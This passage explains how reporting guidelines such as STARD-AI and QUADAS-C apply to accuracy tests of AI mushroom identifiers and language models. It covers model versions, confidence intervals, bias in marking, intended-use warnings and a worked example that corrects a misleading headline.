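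Medical reporting guidelines are useful here because testing a diagnostic tool is much like testing a mushroom identifier. In both cases, the tester compares the tool's answer with a more trustworthy one. STARD-AI, a guideline for studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). Barioni, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, list STARD-AI's main additions to the older STARD guideline: where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, how the developers built the algorithm, whether anyone evaluated it on outside data, and fairness. The table's rows on photographs, labels and the comparison system cover similar ground,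 but the table omits fairness. For mushrooms, fairness could mean reporting separate scores for cheap and expensive phones, or for regions with few records.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* notes that two general AI guidelines, TRIPOD-AI and CLAIM, do not fully reflect how language models work, since these models can answer the same question differently each time and learn from vast amounts of public data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* fills part of this gap by recommending that studies report the model's version, access dates, prompt, retrieval sources, output format, comparator and failure modes. Because companies sometimes change a model without saying so, it also recommends that researchers keep transcripts and disclose when the vendor doesn't guarantee a stable version. Without these records, GPT-6 Astra's 54% could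 become impossible to check once OpenAI retires the model.

*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a checklist for judging whether a comparison between two systems is biased. It covers whether both systems saw the same cases or randomly assigned ones, and whether whoever interpreted one test's results knew the other's. The second point matters when people mark free-form answers, because a marker who knows that an answer came from a famous chatbot may mark it more or less generously.

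Some published results already follow good practice. NIST's *AITE Test Results* page gives each score with a 95% interval, the submission date and the version of the test. Quesma has published enough for others to repeat its test, but neither of its posts gives intervals, so readers have to work out for themselves which differences between models could be due to chance.

The intended use is the easiest item to report and the one most likely to protect someone. GBIF's page says the Danish fungus model is unsuitable for distinguishing edible from inedible mushrooms and for foraging apps. This warning applies however accurate the model is, because a forager can't judge the risk of eating a mushroom from the name of its most likely species.

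A news site could summarise Quesma's results with this invented headline:

> AI identifies wild mushrooms with 85% accuracy, beating dedicated apps

The 85% is Gemini 3.8 Flash's score when any of its five guesses could be right, and no app took the test. An accurate version would be longer:

In September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was given 1,040 photographs of 55 mushroom species, one at a time, with no list of names to choose from. Its first guess was right for 65% of the photographs (95% interval 62% to 68% for these species), and the right name was among its five guesses for 85%. The photographs were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Two earlier versions misidentified about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species. No mushroom app was given the same test, and these results are not a safe basis for deciding what to eat.
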